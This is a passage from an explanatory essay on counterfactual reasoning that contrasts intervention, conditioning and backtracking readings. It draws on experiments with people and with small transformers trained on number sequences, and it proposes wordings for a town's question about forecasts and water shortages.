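| Backtracking | 64.6 | 75.4 |
| Intervention | 72.2 | 77.2 |

Random guessing scores 83.2. In the best model, people carry each earlier answer forward about two thirds of the time.

Under that model, people treat every premise as an observation, so they always backtrack, but often only to a nearby cause that nobody has mentioned. In the firing squad story, they might suppose that one soldier ignored the order, which leaves the officer's decision unchanged. They then seem to be intervening to anyone who asks only about the officer. Navarre and colleagues suggest that this is why the word "failed" reduces backtracking, because it points to a fault inside the component.

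If this is right, the first resident may also be backtracking, by assuming a fault in the press that nobody noticed on a clear night. The water forecast would be the same as under an intervention. But the evidence for this comes from one experiment with abstract components, and a hidden fault is hard to tell apart from an intervention when people answer questions only about the visible parts.

Designers also shouldn't copy a stability value from these studies. The value is very close to 1 in the best model for the order data, 0.29 in the backtracking model that ignores earlier answers, and 0.53 in Lucas and Kemp, so it seems to depend on the task and on the rest of the model.

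### Counterfactual arithmetic in small transformers

A language model learns from text in which people use both readings, so there is no strong reason to expect it to settle on one. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, tested a more basic ability by training small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences of numbers instead of text.

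Each sequence contains pairs of numbers, x and y, where y is a multiple of x plus some noise. The multiple is the same throughout a sequence but can differ between sequences. At the end, the sequence points back to one pair and gives a new value for x, and the network has to predict what y would have been. Suppose the multiple is 2 and the pair is x = 3, y = 7. The noise must have been 1, so if x had been 5, y would have been 11. The network has to work out the noise, as in the first of Pearl's three steps, and then reuse it.

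A 12-layer transformer modelled on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, came close to the lowest possible error on new sequences once it had seen enough pairs. It also needed fewer pairs than three older kinds of network. When Miller and colleagues removed the attention layers, which let a transformer look back at earlier items, the model did no better than always guessing the average.

This tests general counterfactual skill. It detects a network that just conditions on x = 5 and ignores the original pair, since that network would answer 10. But it can't distinguish intervening from backtracking. Only x's own background variable could have made x different, and that variable affects y only through x, so both readings give 11.

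Backtracking and non-backtracking counterfactuals would give different answers to the reverse question, "If y had been 11, what would x have been?" Intervening on y leaves x at 3. Backtracking attributes part of the change in y to x, and the best estimate for x is 4.6 if its background variable and the noise can vary equally. The regression task includes only questions about y.

The networks in that task are also never given English sentences, so the results can't show whether a chatbot distinguishes "prevented" from "not operating". Neither that task nor the experiments on people include forecasts, read or unread. When Fornasiere and colleagues begin a question with "I know you may give a different answer", they are relying on an effect of wording that would need to be tested separately.

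A researcher could use the town for such a test by giving a language model the frequencies of storms and breakdowns, asking about the water in several wordings, and comparing its answers with the calculated ones. For the evening, an answer of 0.24 would point to an intervention and 0.476 to conditioning. The researcher should start a new conversation for each wording, because a model that can see its earlier answers might carry them forward as people do.

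### The town's question in three wordings

The experiments suggest how to make the town's question less ambiguous:

| Reading | Wording |
|---|---|
| Intervention | "Suppose somebody steps in tonight and keeps everyone from reading the forecast, for a reason unrelated to the weather, the press or the shops. What is the chance that the shops run out tomorrow?" |
| Conditioning | "Suppose you learn tomorrow morning that nobody has read the forecast, and you learn nothing else. What is the chance that the shops run out tomorrow?" |
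| Backtracking | "Last night was clear, the press ran and everyone read the forecast. Suppose you had found instead that nobody had read it, for one of the usual reasons. What would have to have been different last night? And what is the chance that the shops would have run out?" |

In the intervention wording, somebody steps in, as in some of Sloman and Lagnado's questions, and does so for a reason other than the storm. The conditioning wording is about something the listener may really learn, so it has to be asked before anyone knows what happened that night.

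The backtracking wording states what actually happened, then asks about the causes before asking about the outcome, the order that produced more backtracking. It also uses Lewis's phrase "would have to have been" and presents the premise as something the listener finds. Von Kügelgen and colleagues mark the difference similarly, writing "had Y been 3" for an intervention and "had Y instead been observed to be" 3 for backtracking.

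People may still read the question another way. In one of Sloman and Lagnado's experiments, a lead barrier blocked one of two light beams from the same source, and a quarter of the students thought the source would not have been shining either. A town that wants the no-influence forecast should therefore add this sentence to the intervention wording: "The weather, the press and the water already on order are exactly as they would otherwise have been." If it asks at breakfast, it should also state that the night was clear.

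For backtracking, no such sentence is enough, because the town also has to specify the measure of closeness.
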